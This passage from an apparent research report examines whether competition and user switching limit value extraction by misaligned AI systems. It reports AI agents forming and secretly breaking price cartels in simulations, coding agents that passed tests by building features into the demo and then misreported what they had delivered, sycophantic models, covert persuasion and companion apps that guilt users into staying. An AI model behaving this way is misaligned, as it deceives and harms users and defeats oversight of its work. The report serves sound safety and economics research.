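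Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Having different companies' models in a market therefore didn't reliably protect buyers, and the combination of Gemini and Claude was the most collusive of all. The market with one of each model had an average price of 1.41, not far above the competitive price of 1.33, but once Lee allowed for the number of combinations he had tested, this result could also have been due to chance.

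The sellers that kept prices high didn't gain the most. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle highest, yet in mixed markets it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and sold more. Fish and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave their two firms different instructions. An owner who compared results would have a reason to replace the model that led prices up, which might weaken collusion over time, but owners in these experiments couldn't replace their models.

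Keppo and colleagues found that some differences between systems affected prices more than others. Replacing one of two large models with a smaller one barely changed the price, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices at 1.51 or 1.58, depending on whether the program was still learning. Differences did less to prevent high prices with GPT-5-mini. Two patient copies charged 2.31 on average, and the price was still 2.00 when only one was patient and 2.09 when only one could see its rival's past prices, all above the monopoly price.

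They also report that collusion faded as the number of sellers rose from three to five, but they compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers. That price falls as more sellers enter. Calculating the competitive and monopoly prices for each number of sellers from the same demand formula gives a different picture:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap |
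|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

The last column shows how far prices rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. When there were five sellers, they never settled on a price, so their figure is the average of the lowest prices in the final period. With three sellers, prices were exactly at the monopoly level. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, but prices stayed well above the competitive level.

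### What broke collusion up

One seller that ignores the others may help buyers more than several that respond to one another. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 compete, and they charged an average of 1.73. After Garra added a third seller whose prices varied at random around 1.47, the original two cut their average price to 1.33, slightly below the new competitive price of 1.38. Any third seller would have caused part of this fall, but a rival that takes little whatever the others do is still valuable, because they can't get it to join them by threatening a price war.

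Garra also tested penalties. On a price index like Lee's, the two sellers scored 0.57 without intervention. A warning in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. Deducting money from their profits when prices stayed high reduced it to 0.08, although nobody had told the models about the deductions. He ran each version only seven times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

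Telling models not to collude has had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues gave two patient copies of GPT-5-mini a plain instruction to avoid collusion, their average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, almost the cost of supply. But in Lee's *Institutional AI* (2026), where models chose how much to sell instead of what to charge, a ban in the instructions didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. A misaligned system might also ignore an instruction that conflicted with its goals. Penalties are more promising for such systems, if they reduce something the systems value.

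### Cartels among vending machines

Unlike the sellers in the pricing experiments, those in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, can talk to each other. Arena is the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, in which, according to Epoch AI, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. The models' instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance.

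According to a summary by Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with all three of its competitors, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They explicitly agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The models came from three different companies, and nobody had told them to form a cartel.

Later models differed in how readily they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. At one point it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

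Rival systems can agree to fix prices and then break the agreement. In a round that Andon Labs published in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that the models were buying at $1.50 a bottle. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

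Undercutting the other sellers is the temptation in the collusion rule. At $2.15, each seller would make 65 cents on a third of the bottles. If all the buyers went to the cheapest machine, a seller charging $2.14 would make 64 cents on every bottle, for almost three times the total profit, until the others responded. Impatience doesn't explain the betrayal well, because the competition lasted a simulated year and prices could change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol may have expected little retaliation or misjudged.

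TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's competitors undercut it. Opus 5 also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Press reports disagree about which model made the most money, so the round doesn't show whether breaking agreements was profitable.

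In the simulation, models from different companies started cartels without prompting, as Yudkowsky would expect, but they kept cheating each other instead of acting as a single agent. They couldn't inspect each other's code, so the simulation didn't test the method of coordination he considers most important.

### From prices to extraction

Much of what a misaligned system takes from its users may be hidden, unlike a price. This makes collusion harder to police, because rivals may not notice when one of them takes less. In Keppo and colleagues' model, if a price war would leave two sellers with no profit, they can sustain collusion only with a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the chance that one notices the other undercutting. The threshold is 0.5 if they always notice and 0.91 if they notice one time in ten. But rivals also have less need to collude, because a system that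 secretly takes less doesn't attract users who can't tell the difference. Several systems could each take a lot without coordinating. Collusion therefore matters mainly for terms that people can compare, such as fees, advertising and commissions.

The simulated sellers were also doing what their owners wanted, since their owners would profit from high prices. This makes the experiments most relevant when a company benefits from what its system takes, as with sponsored recommendations. They are less relevant to an agent that diverts its owner's computing capacity, because the owner wants the diversion to stop and a company that sells such agents could win customers by offering one that diverts less. To collude, these agents would have to work against both the people who pay for them and the companies that train them. If one company controlled most of the agents, like the large controller in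 Pinter's model, they wouldn't need to collude.

The buyers were simulated with a formula and could always refuse to buy, which kept the most profitable price at around 2. People who can't do without AI systems would have less protection, though real customers can also complain, sue or use their own assistant to bargain. Because sellers couldn't seize what buyers had, the experiments can't show whether patient systems would choose collusion over theft.

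### What evidence would settle the matter

Researchers could test directly whether rival agents collude to take more from people. Several agents would do real work for paid participants while pursuing a private goal that uses up some of the participants' money or computing capacity. Participants could move their work between agents at any time. If three agents from different companies left participants with about as little as a single agent with no rivals did, the ability to switch would hardly be protecting them. If each added agent reduced the total taken, competition would be limiting participants' losses even without aligned systems.

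High takings alone wouldn't prove collusion, as the GPT sellers' drifting prices show. A better test would be to add an agent that takes less for a few periods and see how the others respond. Competing agents would match it and stay at the lower level, while colluding agents would punish it and later return to taking more. Repeating the test while hiding each agent's takings from the others would show how much their behaviour depends on watching their rivals.

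Patience and code inspection need separate tests. To test patience, researchers could tell agents that a replacement will take over soon, and vary whether it shares their private goal. To test code inspection, they could let two agents read each other's instructions and code before a single encounter. If the agents then kept deals they would otherwise have broken, that would support Yudkowsky's argument. The evidence would be stronger if more capable models kept such deals more reliably, and if models from different companies kept them as reliably as copies of the same model.

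Records from real markets could show whether the results hold outside the laboratory. Economists could compare places or trades where one, some or all competitors have adopted AI agents, as in the study of German petrol stations. For assistants that recommend products, economists could track how much commission customers end up paying as new assistants enter the market, and whether that amount falls when one of them takes no commission.

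## Whether people notice what is being taken

People will leave an AI system over a loss only if they notice the loss and trace it to that system. Collina and colleagues assume that users can judge each provider before choosing one, but for many AI services, users couldn't do so even afterwards.

### Goods whose quality buyers can't judge

A buyer can inspect clothes before she pays for them, and she finds out what a wine is like when she drinks it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence goods for things whose quality she may be unable to judge even after using them. Car repair is a standard example. The owner can tell whether her car runs, but not whether it needed the new part on her bill, or whether the mechanic fitted one at all.

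A mechanic can cheat a customer by doing too little to fix the problem (undertreatment), doing more than the repair needs (overtreatment), or charging for work he didn't do (overcharging). A coding agent could likewise deliver a program that fails later, run up a computing bill on needless work, or report checks it never ran.

Cheating persists in markets with plenty of sellers. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a study in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In another study, taxi drivers in Athens overcharged on 20% of ordinary rides and 37% of rides where the passenger mentioned that an employer would pay.

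To find out what restrains such sellers, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran an experiment with 936 people. In each of 16 rounds, a buyer had either a minor or a major problem and didn't know which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and she could earn 1.6 by staying out of the market. The main results were:

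| Market | Average price paid | Undertreatment of major problems | Buyers' average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller per buyer | 7.08 | 53% | 1.00 |
| Competing sellers | 5.35 | 73% | 1.21 |
| Competing sellers whom buyers could recognise | 5.80 | 64% | 0.94 |
| Competing sellers who had to solve the problem | 5.42 | none | 4.56 |

Competition lowered prices, which buyers could see, but didn't reduce undertreatment. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, though this could be due to chance. Buyers would have earned more by staying out of the market unless the rules forced sellers to solve the problem, which economists call liability. Liability worked so well partly because the experimenters enforced it automatically, whereas a real customer would have to prove that the seller had failed her.

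Buyers reacted to what they could see. In markets where they could neither choose nor recognise sellers, they traded again in the next round 57% of the time after a seller had solved their problem, but only 32% of the time after a seller had undertreated them. They couldn't react to overcharging in the same way, because a buyer whose problem was solved at a high price didn't know which treatment she had received.

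Dulleck and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments by the economists Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers learned the quality of each purchase after making it. Competition did lead sellers in those experiments to provide better quality, because they wanted buyers to return. A shopper who receives a plastic watch case instead of the silicone one in El and Zou's sales pitch can also discover the difference after buying, but someone who receives adequate advice doesn't learn that it was needlessly expensive.

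AI agents might make better buyers, since they know more about medicine or car repair than most customers do. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested this by having copies of GPT-5.1 act as both buyers and sellers in the same market. Competition again lowered prices, and from the fourth round almost every buyer took part. Sellers told to maximise their own earnings still planned to undertreat nearly every major problem. The buyers looked for low prices and largely ignored what sellers could gain by cheating.

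These buyers earned less when they could recognise individual sellers. The four buyers in a market earned a total of 55 over 16 rounds, compared with 160 when sellers were anonymous and 102 if they had all stayed out. When the sellers had no stated objective, the effect reversed, and buyers earned 184 with recognisable sellers and 103 with anonymous ones. Telling sellers to care about fairness or about everyone's total earnings eliminated most undertreatment. In these simulations, the sellers' objectives mattered much more than whether buyers could leave them.

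### How long a hidden loss can last

Suppose a user has a probability p of noticing a loss in each period, and leaves as soon as she notices one. On average, she stays for 1/p periods, which is two periods if p is 0.5 and 20 if p is 0.05.

Even a fairly observant user can have a low p. She might notice something wrong in one period out of five, blame the AI system half of those times, and move to a rival half of the times she blames it. Her p would then be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

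In the earlier example, a woman would put up with losing 20 a year but not more. Suppose her system takes 35 a year, much of it covertly, and loses her for good if she finds out. If its discount factor is δ, the two courses are worth:

taking 20 openly = 20/(1 − δ)

taking 35 until she notices = 35/(1 − δ(1 − p))

With δ at 0.9 and p at 0.05, taking 20 is worth 200 to the system and taking 35 is worth about 241, so it takes 35. It would hold back if she noticed at least 8% of the time. That threshold rises to 75% when δ is 0.5 and falls below 1% when δ is 0.99. A very patient system can therefore be deterred even by poor detection, because it highly values the future gains it would lose if she noticed.

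This calculation treats p as fixed, but small losses are harder to notice than large ones. Suppose the woman's output varies by about 10 from year to year for reasons unrelated to the system (a standard deviation of 10). The random error in an average over n years is 10/√n. If a loss stands out once it is twice that error, she needs (20/loss)² years to detect it:

- a loss of 10 a year takes 4 years,
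- a loss of 5 takes 16 years,
- a loss of 2 takes 100 years.

A system that takes a little from many people could therefore escape notice indefinitely. But if 100 people like her pooled their records, and their good and bad years were unrelated, they could detect the loss of 2 within a year. An organisation that collects such records can detect losses too small for any one user to notice.

### Systems that people like better although they do harm

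In the cases discussed so far, the user stays because she notices nothing. She might also prefer the system that serves her worse. The best evidence for this preference comes from sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Compared with people who talked to a critical version, those who talked to a flattering one were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people in the flattered group rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The two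 groups described their chatbots as objective about equally often.

The comparison exaggerates how much people prefer flattery, because the critical version was told to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Many people would avoid such an adviser even if they wanted honesty. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar preference in everyday tasks. Users gave an objective assistant average ratings of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for an ordinary assistant.

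The preference doesn't seem to depend on a single flattering conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks. By the end of that study, users of a sycophantic system were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their social lives. When people could choose among response styles, most chose the sycophantic one, because it made them feel understood and not because they thought its advice was better.

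If someone knowingly chooses comfort over good advice, giving them comfort isn't extraction. But the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment thought they were getting an honest assessment. A company that competed for their ratings would have a reason to make its system worse for them.

OpenAI came close to doing this by accident. On April 25, 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that this weakened a signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI later explained that its tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model was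 slightly off.

The company withdrew the update the following week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback and thanks the people who had spoken up. In Hirschman's terms, this looks more like voice than exit. The episode also shows that people can notice flattery when it is blatant and starts suddenly. A model that became slightly more flattering each month might not provoke the same reaction.

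### Agents that pass the test without doing the job

Firms that buy coding agents can check the work more rigorously than people can check personal advice, but they may check the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two commercial coding agents a working data table, which displays rows and columns on a web page, and asked them to rebuild it as a library of parts that other programmers could reuse. The researchers scored the result by running 222 tests on a small demonstration program that was supposed to use the library.

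In six runs, the agents couldn't use the tests, and they built genuine but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked but couldn't see the test code. Eleven of those runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the eleven, the agent had put at least one major feature, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration program, and the library's own version was missing or unused.

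Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run with a perfect score, they disabled the library's column-resizing code, and all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In another, where the demonstration did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The agents' reports didn't reveal the problem. One agent described a finished library that had passed 222 tests, although it had written a single 1,758-line file and no library. A customer who relied on the score and the report would find out only when she tried to reuse the parts, perhaps months later and after paying for more work.

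This example covers only one task and 18 runs, and nothing suggests that the agents were pursuing goals of their own. It is still useful because the two agents differed. With the tests available, the agent based on GPT-5.5 had the problem in five of six runs, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.7 had it in two of six. Customers who knew this could have switched to the better agent, but test scores alone gave them no reason to.

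### How little hidden persuasion achieved

A system may have little effect on people even when they can't see what it is doing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users used the unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

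The hidden campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up the policy. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about economics. Brief mentions also had little effect. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

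The campaign did raise some suspicion. Its targets rated the chatbot slightly higher than other users did for being biased and trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 of a point on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Open persuasion aroused much more suspicion, so a company that argued harder to get a larger effect would have been easier to catch.

These results seem to conflict with Salvi and colleagues' experiment, in which a chatbot got most people to choose sponsored books and few noticed. The different situations probably explain this. The book buyers had asked for a recommendation and were about to choose, so the chatbot could influence the choice in every conversation, and most buyers had no settled view to overcome. Velez and colleagues' chatbot could act only when a particular subject came up, which was rare, and then it had to change an opinion.

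Much of what a misaligned system takes would resemble the book purchase. A shopping assistant influences a decision each time someone uses it, and an agent that diverts computing power doesn't need to persuade anyone. The political experiment is therefore good evidence that secretly influencing beliefs is harder than many people fear, but weak evidence that hidden commissions or diverted resources would be small.

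### What would make exit better informed

Independent evaluators could measure what individual users can't. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could send it the same questions over time and look for changes. Evaluators need access to the version that customers actually use, including any personalisation, and the system mustn't be able to detect the tests. They also have to know what to look for. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and researchers found the problem with the coding agents only when they checked which code the demonstration used.

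Reputation needs less expertise but works less well. In Dulleck and colleagues' markets without competition, overcharging fell from 88% to 62% when buyers could recognise sellers, but undertreatment hardly changed. Reputation can also do harm. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) describes a model by Ely and Välimäki in which dishonest experts always recommend the major treatment, so honest experts avoid recommending it, even to people who need it, for fear of looking dishonest. An AI adviser that competed on its reputation for thrift might similarly fail to mention an expensive repair that a user needed.

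A user could also ask a second model to check the first. Economists have studied the equivalent for doctors and mechanics, where one expert diagnoses the problem and another treats it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report an experiment in which this separation reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%. Separating the roles also fails if the two experts collude, and a second opinion doesn't help if every expert would give the same dishonest answer. The second model therefore must have no stake in the sale and make different mistakes from the first.

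The second model also mustn't raise too many false alarms. Suppose that 5% of a system's recommendations are slanted, and that the second model flags 80% of those but also 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95. A user who left at the first warning would usually be leaving because of honest advice. She would do better to put the same questions to several systems and compare how often the second model flags each one.

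A provider that serves people well could also try to prove it. Erlei's *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) examined a market in which human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model. Experts who cared about their customers could win business from selfish ones if customers could read the model's instructions. This works only if the model follows those instructions, and a misaligned system might show customers good instructions while pursuing something else.

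### Whether customers leave worse-behaved systems

None of these studies followed people as they moved between real AI providers. Users in Velez and colleagues' study said they were less willing to continue, but they didn't use the chatbot measurably less. That isn't surprising, since the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. The sycophancy studies mostly measured ratings and intentions.

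The experiment to test for collusion, in which paid participants could move their work between AI assistants, could also show whether people leave assistants that treat them worse. The researchers would make some assistants take more than others and record exactly how much each person lost. If people left the assistants that took the most, and left sooner the more they lost, the ability to switch would be limiting their losses without outside help.

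The researchers could then give a random half of the participants an accurate monthly statement of what each assistant had taken from them. If only that half moved to assistants that took less, ignorance would be the main obstacle, and independent evaluation could help a lot. Companies could run the same test with real customers by publishing evaluations at different times in different places and tracking who left. If people stayed despite seeing accurate figures, better information wouldn't be enough, and the researchers would have to find out whether attachment, inconvenience or a lack of better alternatives was keeping them.

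## What it costs to leave, and whether the alternatives differ

A user who knows what her AI system takes from her may stay because switching is expensive or because the alternatives would treat her no better. In Thompson's model switching is free, so users leave a system that takes from them whenever a rival would take less.

### Adding a moving cost to Thompson's model

The following extension isn't in Thompson's paper. Suppose that leaving costs a person c once, on top of the f she will lose in each later period under the rival. If her current system has just taken H, she can't get it back by moving. But she would lose f instead of H in every later period. With her own discount factor δ, that saving is worth δ(H − f)/(1 − δ) today, so she moves only if:

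δ(H − f)/(1 − δ) ≥ c

The same reasoning applies to any amount that a system takes regularly. The most she will put up with losing in each period is:

f + c(1 − δ)/δ

The second term is how much more than its rival the system can take. If moving costs 50, it depends on her patience as follows:

| Her discount factor (δ) | Extra the system can take each period |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 |
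| 0.7 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 |

People's patience has no effect in Thompson's version, but it has a large effect here. The woman in this report's first example would stay until she was losing more than 20 a year, because she compared the whole moving cost of 15 with only one year's saving. If she also counts later years, with a discount factor of 0.9, she will leave once the system takes more than about 6.7 a year.

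Even a patient person may have little reason to move if the benefit won't last. Suppose there is a 40% chance each year that she would have to move again anyway, because the rival's developer withdraws it or worsens its terms. Her effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.54, and the extra that her present system can take rises from 5.6 to about 43. The rapid replacement of AI models therefore weakens exit in two ways, because it gives users less reason to move and systems less reason to protect their future income.

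The formula also assumes that she can pay c. If the system steals enough from her, she may be unable to pay it and so unable to switch, however much she would save later.

### Attracting customers cheaply and charging them later

In *Competition when Consumers Have Switching Costs* (1995), the economist Paul Klemperer describes how sellers behave when customers find it costly to switch. They choose between a low price to win new customers and a high price to profit from those already tied in. New sellers tend to set the low price and established sellers the high one.

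Suppose two sellers offer the same service and a customer would lose 15 by switching. Next year, the seller she has chosen can charge her up to 15 more than its rival would. At a discount factor of 0.9, that extra 15 is worth 13.5 today, so the sellers may cut their initial prices by up to 13.5 to attract her. If they cut prices by the full 13.5, she saves at the start most of the extra she will pay later. Klemperer argues, however, that in practice switching costs generally raise prices overall.

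A new customer gets an early discount only if sellers expect to profit from her later, and she can judge whether the discount is large enough only if she also expects this. A user who doesn't foresee hidden commissions won't ask for compensation. When a seller has to treat everyone alike, new customers can protect existing ones, because worse terms would put newcomers off. An AI system that adapts to each user could avoid this restraint by treating its longest-standing users worst.

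Visible prices for AI models don't yet follow this pattern. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that models whose developers keep the weights private mostly stayed at their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Their successors were often more capable and launched at a similar price. This is reassuring about fees, but less so about advertising or steering, which a company can add without changing the price.

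### What people can't take with them

People who are free to leave can't always take everything they own with them. In *The Implications of Competition among Jurisdictions* (1981), the economists Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz found that competition for residents, as in Tiebout's theory, would not completely stop local governments from overtaxing, even with many towns and residents who could move freely, because land can't move. A government can still take some of the land's value, since an owner who leaves has to sell, and buyers will pay less for heavily taxed land.

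Some AI users have income that, like income from land, they can't take with them when they switch providers. A woman who sells through a marketplace run by her AI provider may earn 70% of her income from work she could do anywhere and 30% from customers who know her only through that marketplace. A rival limits how much the provider can take from the 70%, but the only limit on what it can take from the 30% is the point at which she would give up that business.

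Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish agents that people bring with them from agents that a platform provides. A person's own agent can carry her instructions and data from one shop to another. A platform's agent may work better on that platform, but it is harder to take elsewhere and may steer her towards what the platform wants to sell. Platforms might also slow or block outside agents. And if her own agent holds her records for every shop she uses, she can easily leave any shop but may find it much harder to leave the agent.

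### How readily users change models

Changing models can take software developers very little work. OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets them use hundreds of models through one connection. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used its records to study three model releases. Developers adopted the new models quickly, and usage settled within a few weeks. Popular apps for programming and chat used several models at once.

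However, developers can switch models quickly while staying with the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, developers moved to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose use fell sharply, while use of other companies' models barely changed.

Demirer and colleagues followed the market through 2025 and added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December had been available in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point. Azure's records, which cover more established firms, show less switching. In a typical month, more than half of firms used a single model. Most firms that used several put over 90% of their usage on one, which suggests they were trying out the others rather than dividing their work among them.

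The same researchers also measured how customers respond to price when the product is identical. Several hosts may sell access to the same openly released model, so customers can change hosts and keep using the same model. A host that raised its price by 10% lost only about a tenth of its usage. If moving were free and customers were paying attention, it should have lost nearly all of it. The estimate captures day-to-day changes, and customers might respond more over several months. But it shows that customers don't always leave quickly, even when moving is easy and they are willing to do it.

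Surveys of chatbot users show a similar gap between trying alternatives and relying on them. Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmarks* that 82% of their respondents used at least two assistants, and concluded that switching costs were negligible. But their respondents came largely from online technology communities, and occasionally using a second assistant is easier than giving up the first.

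Zou also asked people to choose between hypothetical plans, and their choices implied that they would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, avoiding them permanently would be worth about $640, so a user should be willing to switch to a rival without them if switching cost her less than that. If she expected the rival to add sponsored answers after a year, switching would be worth only about $73. By the same formula, if switching took $50 worth of her time, her present assistant could take only about 50 cents a month more from her than its rival before she would be better off leaving.

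So if people stay with assistants that cost them several dollars a month more than a rival would, the effort of switching probably isn't the only reason. They may not notice the loss, or they may doubt that the rival is better. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Some of that difference arises because people choose assistants they already trust, but some may arise because people can learn little about a system before using it.

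### Moving an assistant's memory

Many assistants now keep what users tell them from one conversation to the next. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that this makes leaving harder over time, because a new system lacks this memory and users have to teach it their preferences again. It also proposes that strong rights to move the data would weaken the effect.

Companies have begun to offer such transfers without waiting for new rights. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots let people download their conversations, and that Google and Meta let them import chat files from other services. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) advertised the feature again in November. Google accepts files of up to five gigabytes but not project files. Anthropic lets people on all its plans, including the free one, import memories into Claude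 or export them. An import tool helps only if the old provider lets users export their data, and a provider that is losing users has the same reason to resist as Russia's smaller landowners had.

Notes moved to a new system may also be less useful there than they were in the old one. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this with two small open models and 48 invented histories. When the models used each other's notes instead of their own, the first became about 10 percentage points more accurate and the second about 13 points less accurate. This is probably because the second model wrote better notes. In an earlier check, it had kept 86% of the necessary facts, while the first had kept 65%.

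Facts stored in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", moved between the models with almost no change in accuracy. Keeping the original conversations also helped. Goyal and Ray tried to repair bad notes so that the new model reached 90% of the accuracy it achieved with its own notes. This never worked without the conversations, but with them it worked in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. A user who switches is therefore better off taking her full transcripts as well as any summary the old assistant writes for her.

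She may not be able to see everything the old assistant has stored about her. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave invented personal details to five commercial assistants and compared what each one stored with what it showed the user. On average, the visible memory contained about 20% fewer details than the stored memory. If she copied only what she could see, the new assistant would serve her a little worse than the old one for reasons she couldn't identify.

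### When leaving means losing a companion

Some people feel an attachment to a chatbot that they can't transfer by moving files. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, describes users who were emotionally invested in companions whose memory and behaviour the company controlled. One user thought they had only hidden a conversation and later found most of their older chats missing. Others saved their chats themselves, and some tried to rebuild their companions with other technology.

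Companies can exploit this attachment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 real farewells on the six most-downloaded companion apps. About two times in five, the chatbot pressured the user to stay, for example by appealing to guilt or hinting that the user would miss something. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly because they provoked curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

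These replies resemble the "guns" in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, since they make leaving more painful without making staying any better. But people who received them were more likely to say they intended to give up the app, particularly when the language was needy or coercive. The experiments measured how people ended a conversation, not whether they cancelled a subscription, so they don't show that manipulation keeps customers longer.

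Users of GPT-4o had the opposite problem. They wanted to stay, but OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025. The company restored it for paying users after protests, then retired it again in February 2026 despite further protests. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Attached users could threaten to leave, but there were too few of them for OpenAI to lose much if they did. They also couldn't get the same companion elsewhere, because OpenAI hadn't released the model's weights.

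A user can also end up with a different company without switching. Character.AI, a companion service, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. When it announced the result, the company said that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Such a buyer gets customers who are already attached, without having had to win them with good terms. Users who leave can protect their future conversations from the new owner, but leaving doesn't by itself retrieve the old ones, which stay on the company's computers just as Epple and Zelenitz's land stays in place when residents move.

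### What the EU Data Act requires

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is meant to make it easier to leave cloud services. A provider can't require more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. It must keep the data available for at least another 30 days after that. From January 12, 2027, it may not charge for switching.

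The rules cover services that give customers on-demand access to shared, scalable computing resources, including software that runs in the cloud. They probably apply to a business that rents an AI model this way. Many consumer chatbots also seem to fit the definition, but this is less certain because the law was written with cloud computing in mind and doesn't mention chatbots.

The law gives customers a right to their inputs, the resulting outputs and the data generated by their use of the service. However, it excludes providers' trade secrets, and a company might claim that its inferred profile of a user is a trade secret. Providers of basic computing infrastructure must also help customers get comparable results from the new service, but providers of finished software have no such duty. The law can thus reduce c in the formula above, but it doesn't affect f, which depends on how the rival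 behaves.

### Whether the alternatives make the same mistakes

Switching helps only if the new system doesn't share the old one's misalignment. Two companies' apps may run on the same model, since many companies build their products on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A user who moves between such apps pays a different company but still uses much of the system that was causing the trouble.

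Demirer and colleagues counted 651 models on OpenRouter in 2025, but only ten companies made the models with private weights. For many uses, including programming and health, the market was about as concentrated as if two or three companies split it equally.

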